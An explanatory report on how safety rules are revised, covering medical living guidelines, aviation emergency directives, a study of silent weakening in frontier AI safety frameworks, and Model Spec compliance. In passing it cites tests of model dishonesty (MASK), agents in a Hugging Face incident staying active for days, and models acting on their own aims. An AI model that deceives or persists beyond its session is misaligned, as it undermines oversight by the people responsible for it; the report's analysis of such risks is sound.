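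A committee that starts with a draft can argue about specific sentences at its first meeting. People who can't afford to send someone to years of committee meetings can also comment early. But the standards organisation still has to reach consensus afterwards, and there is no evidence yet from any standard of how much time the method saves. The first draft also strongly influences the final one, so NIST could save time by settling questions that a committee would have wanted to debate.

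Public bodies move faster when they write guidance that nobody has to follow:

| Document | First public draft | Publication | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 17 March 2022 | 26 January 2023 | 315 |
| NIST's profile for generative AI | 29 April 2024 | 26 July 2024 | 88 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | 14 November 2024 | 10 July 2025 | 238 |
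| Singapore's framework for AI agents | None | 22 January 2026 | 0 |

These figures leave out work done before the first public draft, so they are a better measure of consultation and approval than of the whole revision. The generative AI profile was quick partly because the core framework already existed. NIST also had a deadline of 270 days, set by a presidential order of October 2023, and published the profile on the last day.

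The EU Code came out 69 days after its legal deadline of 2 May 2025. Its drafters had published three drafts and taken comments from hundreds of organisations and individuals. Because the Code is tied to legal duties, companies had more reason to contest its wording than to contest the wording of NIST's profile.

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026 and then asked for comments and examples, reversing the usual order. The framework advises companies to limit an agent's access and tools before they deploy it, make specific people accountable for it, add technical controls throughout its life, and teach users how to use it responsibly. IMDA said it would revise the framework.

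Companies got advice on agents while still deciding how to use them. If some of it proves wrong, they can ignore that part until the next version. The same approach would be much riskier for a binding standard, since companies would have to follow the mistakes or wait for permission not to.

In the United States, NIST's centre for AI standards began by asking the public in January 2026 how to secure AI agents, and it accepted answers until March. In February, NIST launched a wider programme on standards for agents. The US practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation came out in October. If the January questions contributed to them, the process took about nine months.

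### Living guidelines in medicine

The best evidence that review can be both quick and careful comes from medicine. A conventional clinical guideline often takes two years or more to write. For a living guideline, researchers search for new evidence continuously, and a standing panel updates a single recommendation when the evidence for it changes, leaving the others as they are.

The process has four parts:

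1. Researchers search for new trials every day, week or month, depending on how fast the subject moves.
2. They add each relevant trial to a running analysis and check whether the result has changed enough to matter.
3. If it has, a panel of clinicians, patients and specialists in research methods reconsiders that recommendation.
4. Reviewers check the new wording, and the organisation publishes it with a new date.

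The organisers do most of the preparation before the new evidence arrives. They choose the panel, examine its members' conflicts of interest and agree on a method, and they don't need to repeat these steps for each update.

The Covid-19 pandemic tested the approach. On 16 June 2020, researchers in Britain announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. The World Health Organization published its recommendation on steroids on 2 September, 78 days after the announcement and 47 days after a medical journal published the preliminary results. By then researchers had combined the results of seven trials.

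On the day of the announcement, British health authorities told hospitals they could use the drug. British patients benefited 78 days sooner than if Britain had waited for the WHO. The WHO's slower review added confidence from the other trials and a recommendation against steroids for patients with milder illness. Both decisions were sensible, since the British trial was large and the drug was familiar, while the WHO was writing for every health system in the world.

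The WHO's later change on remdesivir, an antiviral drug, shows how a single recommendation can be revised. In November 2020 the WHO advised against the drug for patients in hospital. A trial published on 22 December 2021 found that early treatment kept high-risk patients out of hospital, and the WHO recommended the drug for such patients on 22 April 2022, 121 days later. That is slower than the 90-day target that The BMJ, a medical journal, set for its own series of rapid recommendations, but far quicker than rewriting a whole guideline.

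Working at this speed takes many people. The running analysis of Covid-19 drugs behind the WHO's advice had dozens of authors. Australia's national taskforce on Covid-19 treatment searched for evidence daily and at first published updates every week. It relied on a paid evidence team and well over a hundred clinicians, and it stopped updating its guidelines once its funding ended.

A developer's framework would need a smaller team. If it contains 60 commitments and someone spends half a day a month checking each one against incidents, test results and current practice, the checks take 30 working days a month, or about one and a half full-time jobs. Panels and testing would add to that. A company whose monitoring uses a fifth as much compute as the inference it monitors could afford this work.

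Medicine had advantages during Covid-19 that AI developers lack. Governments treated the pandemic as an emergency, experts gave up their time, and trials with thousands of patients produced clear results. A developer may have to change a rule after one ambiguous incident. Developers can still follow the same order of work, with the panel and the method in place before anyone needs a decision.

### Emergency rules in aviation

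The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally takes comments on a proposed airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in an aircraft, before making it final. If even a quick consultation would cause a dangerous delay, it can send an emergency directive straight to the aircraft's owners and operators, who must comply as soon as they receive it. The FAA then publishes the directive and asks for comments.

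On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, on very little evidence, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel until they had been inspected. The FAA required much more evidence before letting them fly again. It took another 18 days to approve the inspection method, and Boeing revised its instructions during that time.

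An earlier case shows how the route can fail. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to recognise and counter the problem. The directive didn't name the software or require Boeing to change it.

In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a permanent repair the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, the same software activated as in the first crash, and a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA proposed its permanent directive in August 2020, took comments for 45 days, and issued it that November.

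The nine-day directive was fast, but it relied on pilots under extreme stress to compensate for a defect. Acting first is safer when the action removes the danger, as grounding does, than when it relies on people to work around the danger. An emergency rule, like any interim measure, also needs a firm replacement date.

AI developers could copy the 2024 version. The responsible executive could tighten any clause of a framework on the same day, publish the change within a week and consult afterwards. The board would have to confirm, replace or withdraw the change within 60 days. Nobody could use this route to weaken a clause. OpenAI tightened its practice almost this quickly in August 2026, but through interim measures that left the framework itself unchanged.

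### Delays worth keeping

Outside review, testing and consultation can find errors in a draft, but leaving it to wait for a meeting does not improve it.

| Cause of delay | What it can find | How to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Ambiguities and loopholes the drafters can't see | Ask more people at once |
| Testing | Rules that block harmless work or allow something dangerous | Automate it and start during drafting |
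| Consultation | Effects on people the drafters forgot | Limit it to the changed clauses |
| Meeting dates | Nothing | Let approvers decide between meetings |
| Queues | Nothing | Keep some reviewers' time free |
| Bundling unrelated edits | Occasionally, a conflict between two edits | Approve each edit separately |

A finished draft waits an average of six and a half weeks for approval if the board meets every three months, and about two weeks if it meets monthly. Letting the board approve urgent changes by video call removes almost all of that wait without reducing the time directors spend reading.

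Drafts wait much longer when reviewers have little spare time. In a simple model where drafts arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average length of a review, where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If a lawyer needs an average of two days per draft and is busy half the time, drafts wait two days on average before review starts. At 90% busy, they wait 18 days. Hiring a second lawyer shortens the wait because one of them is more likely to be free when a draft arrives, though this means both will sometimes have nothing to review.

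Publishing edits in groups adds a delay that no individual sees. If a company finishes one edit a month and publishes them in groups of six, the first edit waits five months, the last waits none, and the average wait is two and a half months. OpenAI listed 12 key changes when it replaced its first framework after 484 days. One removed the terms "low" and "medium", which had played no part in its work, and OpenAI could surely have published that change earlier. Other changes, such as the new criteria for tracking an ability and the new list of tracked abilities, depended on each other and belonged together.

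Bundling can also hide an important edit among minor ones. In July 2026, Anthropic combined its revised threshold for AI research with typo corrections and a change in who can read complete Risk Reports. The company previously shared them with all staff who had regular clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic said it needed to protect very sensitive information as it grows. But the staff who can read the full report are the ones who can object if the public version leaves out too much. The change in access deserved its own discussion, which a board voting on five changes together may not give it.

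The evidence for cutting the waits is fairly good. The WHO kept its expert panel and its analysis of trials, and saved time mainly by having both ready. Anthropic's board has approved small changes within weeks. Neither case is a direct comparison of quick and slow approval, but a draft seems unlikely to improve while it waits for review.

There is much less evidence on how far a company can shorten the checks themselves. The case of Anthropic's ambiguous threshold suggests that outside readers find real mistakes quickly. Each extra reader raises the chance that somebody spots a problem, as with asking staff about workarounds. Sending a draft to ten people for one week should therefore work better than sending it to two people for five weeks, provided each can read it properly in a week. Legal standards and rules that affect many outsiders need longer reviews, because organisations have to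 consult their own members.

Loosening a rule should also take longer than tightening one. As with interim measures, a company can tighten a rule first and consult afterwards, but should finish its outside review before loosening one. Some edits are hard to classify, as Anthropic's new wording on biological weapons was, so any reviewer who thinks an edit loosens a commitment should be able to require that the outside review be finished first.

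The deletion rule at the invented company needs that slower route because it drops the requirement that a person approve every command. The tester spends two days running the rule against old logs while a lawyer reads it and five engineers from other teams look for loopholes. The drafters spend the next two days fixing the problems these reviewers find, and the tester repeats the test on the fifth day. The executive signs the rule on the sixth working day, in an hour set aside for it, so approval takes just over a week instead of four.

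## Publishing a revision and putting it into practice

If the invented company only posted the new text once the executive had signed the deletion rule, the night shift would have to compare it with the old rule line by line to learn what the agent may now delete, and most of them wouldn't. Readers of a published safety framework have the same problem, and they may not be able to find the old version.

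### Four ways to announce a change

In *Silent Revision*, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute sorts companies' accounts of their own revisions into four kinds and counts how many of 19 revisions fall under each.

| Account | What the company publishes | What a reader can check | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The new text only | Nothing, unless somebody saved the old version | 4 |
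| Narrative | A post explaining the revision | The changes the company chose to discuss | 4 |
| Itemised changelog | A list of separate changes | Each listed item against the text | 6 |
| Redline | A copy with every textual change marked | Every change of wording, though not which ones matter | 5 |

All four revisions published without an account of what changed came from xAI, which makes the Grok models. In June 2026 xAI replaced a numerical limit on deployment with general criteria for acceptable risk. The limit had allowed deployment only if a model was dishonest in less than half of the cases on a test called MASK. A reader would have had to compare the two documents to notice the change.

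A changelog is less useful when its entries are vague. In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the entry for the August edition of the Model Spec ends with "a few other small changes and copy edits". OpenAI doesn't identify these edits, so readers have to compare the editions to check that they are small. The company does keep dated editions online. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), it announced that it would not write a blog post for every update.

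It did write one for the October 2026 edition, and one change in that edition shows how the form of the account affects what readers learn. One principle in the Spec is that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), which paraphrases the post, mentions only expanded guidance on side effects. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), however, OpenAI records in the changelog that the principle now applies at "user level", which means a user can override it.

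Readers had to compare the old and new texts to learn where the principle on side effects had been before. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compared them and found that OpenAI had loosened the principle by moving it down from "root level", where only OpenAI can change an instruction. OpenAI had also added a strict root-level rule that the model should treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation. thezvi also noticed that "love humanity" and "be curious" no longer had their own sections. OpenAI had described this as retiring style guidance, but thezvi objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

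When readers compare two versions of a text, trivial edits can bury important ones. In October OpenAI also renamed the model throughout the Spec, from "the assistant" to "GPT", and a redline would mark every instance. The company could have published the new name in a separate edition a day earlier, so that a redline between that edition and the next would show only the substantive changes.

Anthropic has published a redline for every version of its policy since 2.2 except 3.0, the largest rewrite. Readers needed the most help with that version, though a redline of a complete rewrite would also have been the hardest to follow.

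### How the silent revision study worked

Twelve developers had safety frameworks, and Zhu collected every public version of them, along with each company's account of each revision. The collection holds 43 framework files and nine related documents. When a company had taken an old version offline, the Internet Archive often had a copy. Each file has a digital fingerprint, so other researchers can confirm that they are reading the same text.

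The next step was to trace 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For each commitment, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, moved it to another document, or added it. A change counted as material if it altered any of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- when it applies
- who must act
- how strongly it binds
- what the company discloses
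- what follows from a result.

Replacing "will" with "may" is a material change, for example, while renumbering a section is not.

For each material change, Zhu asked whether somebody who had read only the company's account would know that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change was announced. It was partially announced if the company had named the commitment or its general type but not how it had changed, and silent if the company had not pointed to it at all. The study then calculates two rates for each revision:

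- strict silent revision rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes
- lenient silent revision rate = silent / all material changes

Google DeepMind made 32 material changes to its safety framework between version 2.0 and version 3.0, which it published in September 2025. The company's post announced 8 of them fully and 11 partially, and left out 13. This means that 75% of the changes were not fully announced, including the 41% that were left out entirely.

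One of the 11 partially announced changes concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 set a threshold for a model that could substantially accelerate progress "(e.g. 2x)" from its 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 dropped the figure and used "historical rates" as the comparison. Google DeepMind's post had said it sharpened the definitions of its capability levels, so a reader would have expected more precise definitions.

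Another edit to that sentence may matter more than the loss of "2x". Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress, while version 3.0 covered only one that "has been used" to do so. Read literally, the new threshold applied only after the acceleration had happened. Dropping "2x" need not be material under the study's rules, because an example introduced by "e.g." is only an illustration.

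### What the study found

Eight of the twelve revisions came with a narrative or itemised account, and the strict and lenient rates apply only to those.

| Revision | Account | Words | Items | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 4,710 | 11 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 14,274 | 3 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
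| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemised | 1,971 | 12 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 863 | 3 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 358 | 6 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 1,353 | 7 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | Itemised | 291 | 6 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 2,139 | 3 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Of 392 material changes, 252 (64%; 95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) were silent on the strict count and 118 (30%) on the lenient count. The two counts differ on about a third of the changes, where the company named the subject but did not say what had happened to it.

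Writing more did not obviously help. Anthropic published over 14,000 words about version 3.0 but did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Revisions with more listed items tended to have lower rates, but eight revisions are too few to rule out chance. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each listed six items in about 300 words, and their strict rates were 86% and 48% respectively. Narrative accounts had a higher rate than itemised ones, 70% against 61%, but this could also be chance.

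To test redlines, Zhu traced Anthropic's small revision from 3.0 to 3.1. The redline shows all five material changes, but someone who read only the changelog and the version history entry would have missed two of them. Anthropic didn't state the direction of those two anywhere, so readers of the redline had to work it out themselves.

Across all twelve revisions, companies loosened existing commitments in 230 of 306 changes (75%) by weakening, removing or relocating them. They also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks didn't simply shrink. If these additions are counted as changes, the share that loosened commitments falls to just under half.

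Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict count, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Under a standard test, a gap that large would occur about 2% of the time if direction made no difference. But the test assumes that every edit is independent, and edits in one revision often come from the same few people, so it is safer to treat each revision as a single observation. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, which would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time, though in some revisions the difference was tiny.

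The gap almost disappears on the lenient count, at 33% against 30%. Companies therefore mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as the subject of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to explain that a commitment had become weaker than that one had become stronger. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. Changelog writers may emphasize additions simply because they are proud of them.

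The law has not fixed this so far. California requires a justification for a material change, and the EU Code requires a changelog of how and why the framework changed, so a company could satisfy both with a general sentence about each theme. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67% for the five after it. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. This is a good proposal because the people drafting a revision already know most of what they are changing, and the list would take them perhaps a day.

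### How far to trust the figures

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude models did the first pass and the repeat checks using Zhu's codebook, and Zhu settled the disagreements. Anthropic, which makes Claude, made 165 of the 392 changes. This doesn't mean the coding favours Anthropic, but the result would be more convincing if a second team reached it using human coders or another company's models.

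The coders agreed well on whether a change was material, but much less well on whether a company had announced it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, two further models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against the study's own decisions about announcements, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was "announced" or "partially announced", which can be hard to decide. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped a promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. The study counts this as announced because Anthropic had explained that it was loosening such unilateral commitments in general, although that explanation would not have told a reader that the promise about weights was gone.

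The lenient rate is less reliable than the strict rate. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments also lowers the strict rate, to 49%, because a section passes if the company announced anything in it.

It is also unclear whether 64% is unusually bad or ordinary, because nobody has applied the method to building codes, privacy policies or hospital procedures. The safest conclusion is that readers who rely on a company's own account will miss much of what changed, especially when a promise has become weaker.

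### When a weaker commitment is a correction

The invented company's revision counts as weakening a commitment under the study's coding, because a person no longer has to approve every command. But the company is probably safer than before, because staff had been approving commands without reading them and the new rule requires keeping copies of deleted files.

An outsider could not know this from the two texts alone. The logs of the approvals would settle the question, so the company should publish a summary of them with the rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes the general point that without changelogs and justifications, outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. Both are necessary but not quite enough, because a justification can be vague or untrue.

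When a company openly documents a revision, readers can see what changed and judge it. In 2026, Meta revised its framework to allow it to deploy a model in its "high" risk category if safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower. Previously, the framework barred the release of such models. Meta listed the change in its changelog, with the old and new wording side by side. Readers may think the change reckless or sensible, since a model with effective safeguards might well be safe to release.

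In February 2026 Microsoft changed how often it discusses possible improvements, from every six months to at least every twelve. Its changelog entry, "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", gives a reason but does not mention that the interval doubled. The reason is weak because a company legally required to review every year can still review twice a year.

To judge whether a weaker commitment is a correction, readers need the old and new wording, some evidence that the old rule had failed or become pointless, and an account of what protects people now. They also need to know whether the company was breaking the old rule or about to break it. That doesn't prove bad faith, as Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 showed, but it is a reason to ask for stronger evidence. The most persuasive evidence dates from before the company had a reason to want the change, like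 the invented company's approval logs, which date from before anybody proposed a new rule.

Readers also need to know whether the text they saved is still current. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with an edited file with the same version number. The new file no longer covered models that only matched the best existing ones, and it changed one trigger for withholding a model. Withdrawing old versions causes a similar problem. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but when Zhu collected the files, the company had taken the first three offline, so nobody could check the changelog against them.

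### From the published text to daily work

A revised rule has no effect until people and software follow it. At the invented company, the old rule appears in four other places. The permission software asks for approval of every command, the night-shift handbook explains how to give it, and the agent's written instructions require it to wait. The contract for the contractor who covers weekend nights also repeats the old rule word for word.

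If the company updates these in the wrong order, it could be worse off than before. It should turn on the new protection first and remove the old one last:

1. An engineer makes the software keep a copy of every file the agent deletes.
2. The security tester deletes a test file and restores it.
3. The engineer changes the agent's instructions and the handbook.
4. The software stops asking for approvals, and the interim ban on deletion ends.

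The contract is the easiest part to forget. After the fourth step, the contractor can't do what the contract requires, because the software no longer sends anything to approve. The contractor's staff may then invent a check or assume someone else is doing one. A written agreement on who checks the connection could prevent mistakes like the misunderstanding with an outside partner that left Anthropic's test machines online.

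Staff who are not directly affected by a change may still need to know about it. Nobody told the fighter pilots in Operation Provide Comfort that the helicopters were exempt, though the pilots were relying on the old rule when they assumed the sky was empty. Before publishing a change, the people revising a rule should therefore list who relies on the old version as well as who has to follow the new one.

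It would also help to print three dates on each version, for when the company approved it, published it and put it into force.

### A model trained on an older text

When a developer revises a document about how its models should behave, it also has to change the models. OpenAI can tell its staff about a new Model Spec in an afternoon, but its models have already learned from earlier versions. To change them, the company has to write examples of the new behaviour, train the models on those examples, and test whether they have learned it without getting worse at something else.

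CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that when OpenAI published the October 2026 edition of the Spec, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the document. It was exploring new training methods to help them learn the document's principles. The admission is useful, and it is consistent with OpenAI's presentation of the Spec as a description of the behaviour it is working towards. OpenAI did not publish how large the gap was, which parts of the document it concerned, or when it expected to close it.

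*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gives a rough idea of how well OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. In March, Guo and Wolfe tested the models with 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Spec at the time. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7. An answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

| Model | Answers that complied |
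|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-4o scored low partly because OpenAI changed the Spec after training it. Newer models did better, but their scores seem to have levelled off. With 596 prompts, the sampling error on a score of 87% is nearly three points either way, so the small drop from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking may be due to chance.

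The scores probably make compliance look better than it is in the settings that matter most for safety. Guo and Wolfe used simple everyday requests, with no attempts to trick the model and no work as an agent, which OpenAI tests internally. They also gave every prompt the same weight, so a badly written haiku counts as much as a dangerous answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec also includes commitments about how OpenAI trains and deploys its models, and tests of this kind can't check those.

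OpenAI could publish these clause-by-clause scores again with each new edition. Businesses that build on its models would then know which new rules they can rely on and where they still need their own filter or instruction.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity ability. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks edits to AI companies' policies, soon accused the company of breaking its own Preparedness Framework. It argued that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model at that level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI might also have broken California's Senate Bill 53, which had been in force for five weeks.

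OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only when a model combines High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

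The 2025 framework sets no threshold for long-range autonomy, so under OpenAI's reading the safeguard depended on a condition for which OpenAI had published no test, and OpenAI alone decided whether the model met it. The reading does make some sense, because a model that can't pursue a plan for long has less opportunity to act on aims of its own, and a company shouldn't have to apply a burdensome safeguard against a danger that doesn't exist.

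OpenAI also explained its reading of the clause in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex rather than in a revised framework. Anyone comparing versions of the framework would have missed it, and the silent revision study would not count it because the study excludes system cards. A company can change what a rule requires in practice without editing its text. OpenAI should have published a clarified clause, marked as a material change, early enough for critics to dispute the wording before the release. Almost ten months later, the same clause still seemed to be in force.

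The Hugging Face incident in July shows that the disputed condition was important. The agents stayed active for days, which is the behavior a test of long-range autonomy should predict. The incident does not prove that OpenAI was wrong in February, because it mostly involved a stronger model.

### How outsiders and companies check compliance

About once a year, Anthropic has an outside reviewer check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer can confirm that the board approved a change, that a Risk Report came out on time, or that staff had a way to report a breach. The review isn't meant to assess whether the report's risk estimate was right. METR's review of Anthropic's section on automated research did address that question, which required specialists with access to private figures.

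Frequent revision makes a procedural review harder. Six successive versions of Anthropic's policy were in force between August 2025 and July 2026, so a reviewer would have to judge each decision from that period by the version that applied on the day. The company should keep a dated copy of every version, along with the internal instructions that went with it.

Reviewers of daily work usually have to rely on samples, which can miss violations. If a reviewer checks n randomly chosen cases and finds no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 60 clean cases, the rate could still be as high as 5%, or 200 violations a night at the invented company, where the agent runs 4,000 commands a night. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the reviewer would need about 3,000 clean cases, so for a rule like this it makes more sense to have software check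 every command and people test the software.

Regulators can also do some checking. The EU's AI Office receives each update to a signatory's framework within five business days, so it could compare versions and calculate every signatory's silent revision rate without new powers. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute centered on this kind of uncertainty. A reviewer who finds a clause with two reasonable readings should report it even if the company complied with one of them. The company should then have a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to say which reading is correct and amend the text.

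### Judging whether an update is complete

Publication is only one step in an update. Five questions can show whether the rest has happened:

1. Can readers get the old and new texts, with a list of every material change, its direction and the reason for it?
2. Do the instructions, software and contracts that people actually use match the new text?
3. Has somebody tried what the new rule forbids and confirmed that the safeguards stop it?
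4. Has the organisation named anything it doesn't yet do, with a date for doing it?
5. Has someone who did not write the rule checked how it works since it came into force?

After its first week under the new deletion rule, the invented company can answer yes to all the questions except the second and fifth. The contractor has not yet signed the amended contract, and a day-shift engineer will review the first month's deletions when there are enough to be worth checking.

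OpenAI's October Model Spec does less well. Its changelog gives the new level of the principle on side effects but not the old one, though readers can compare the dated editions. OpenAI admitted that its models don't fully follow the text and set no date for when they will. Its compliance scores are from March, seven months before the October edition, so they don't cover it.
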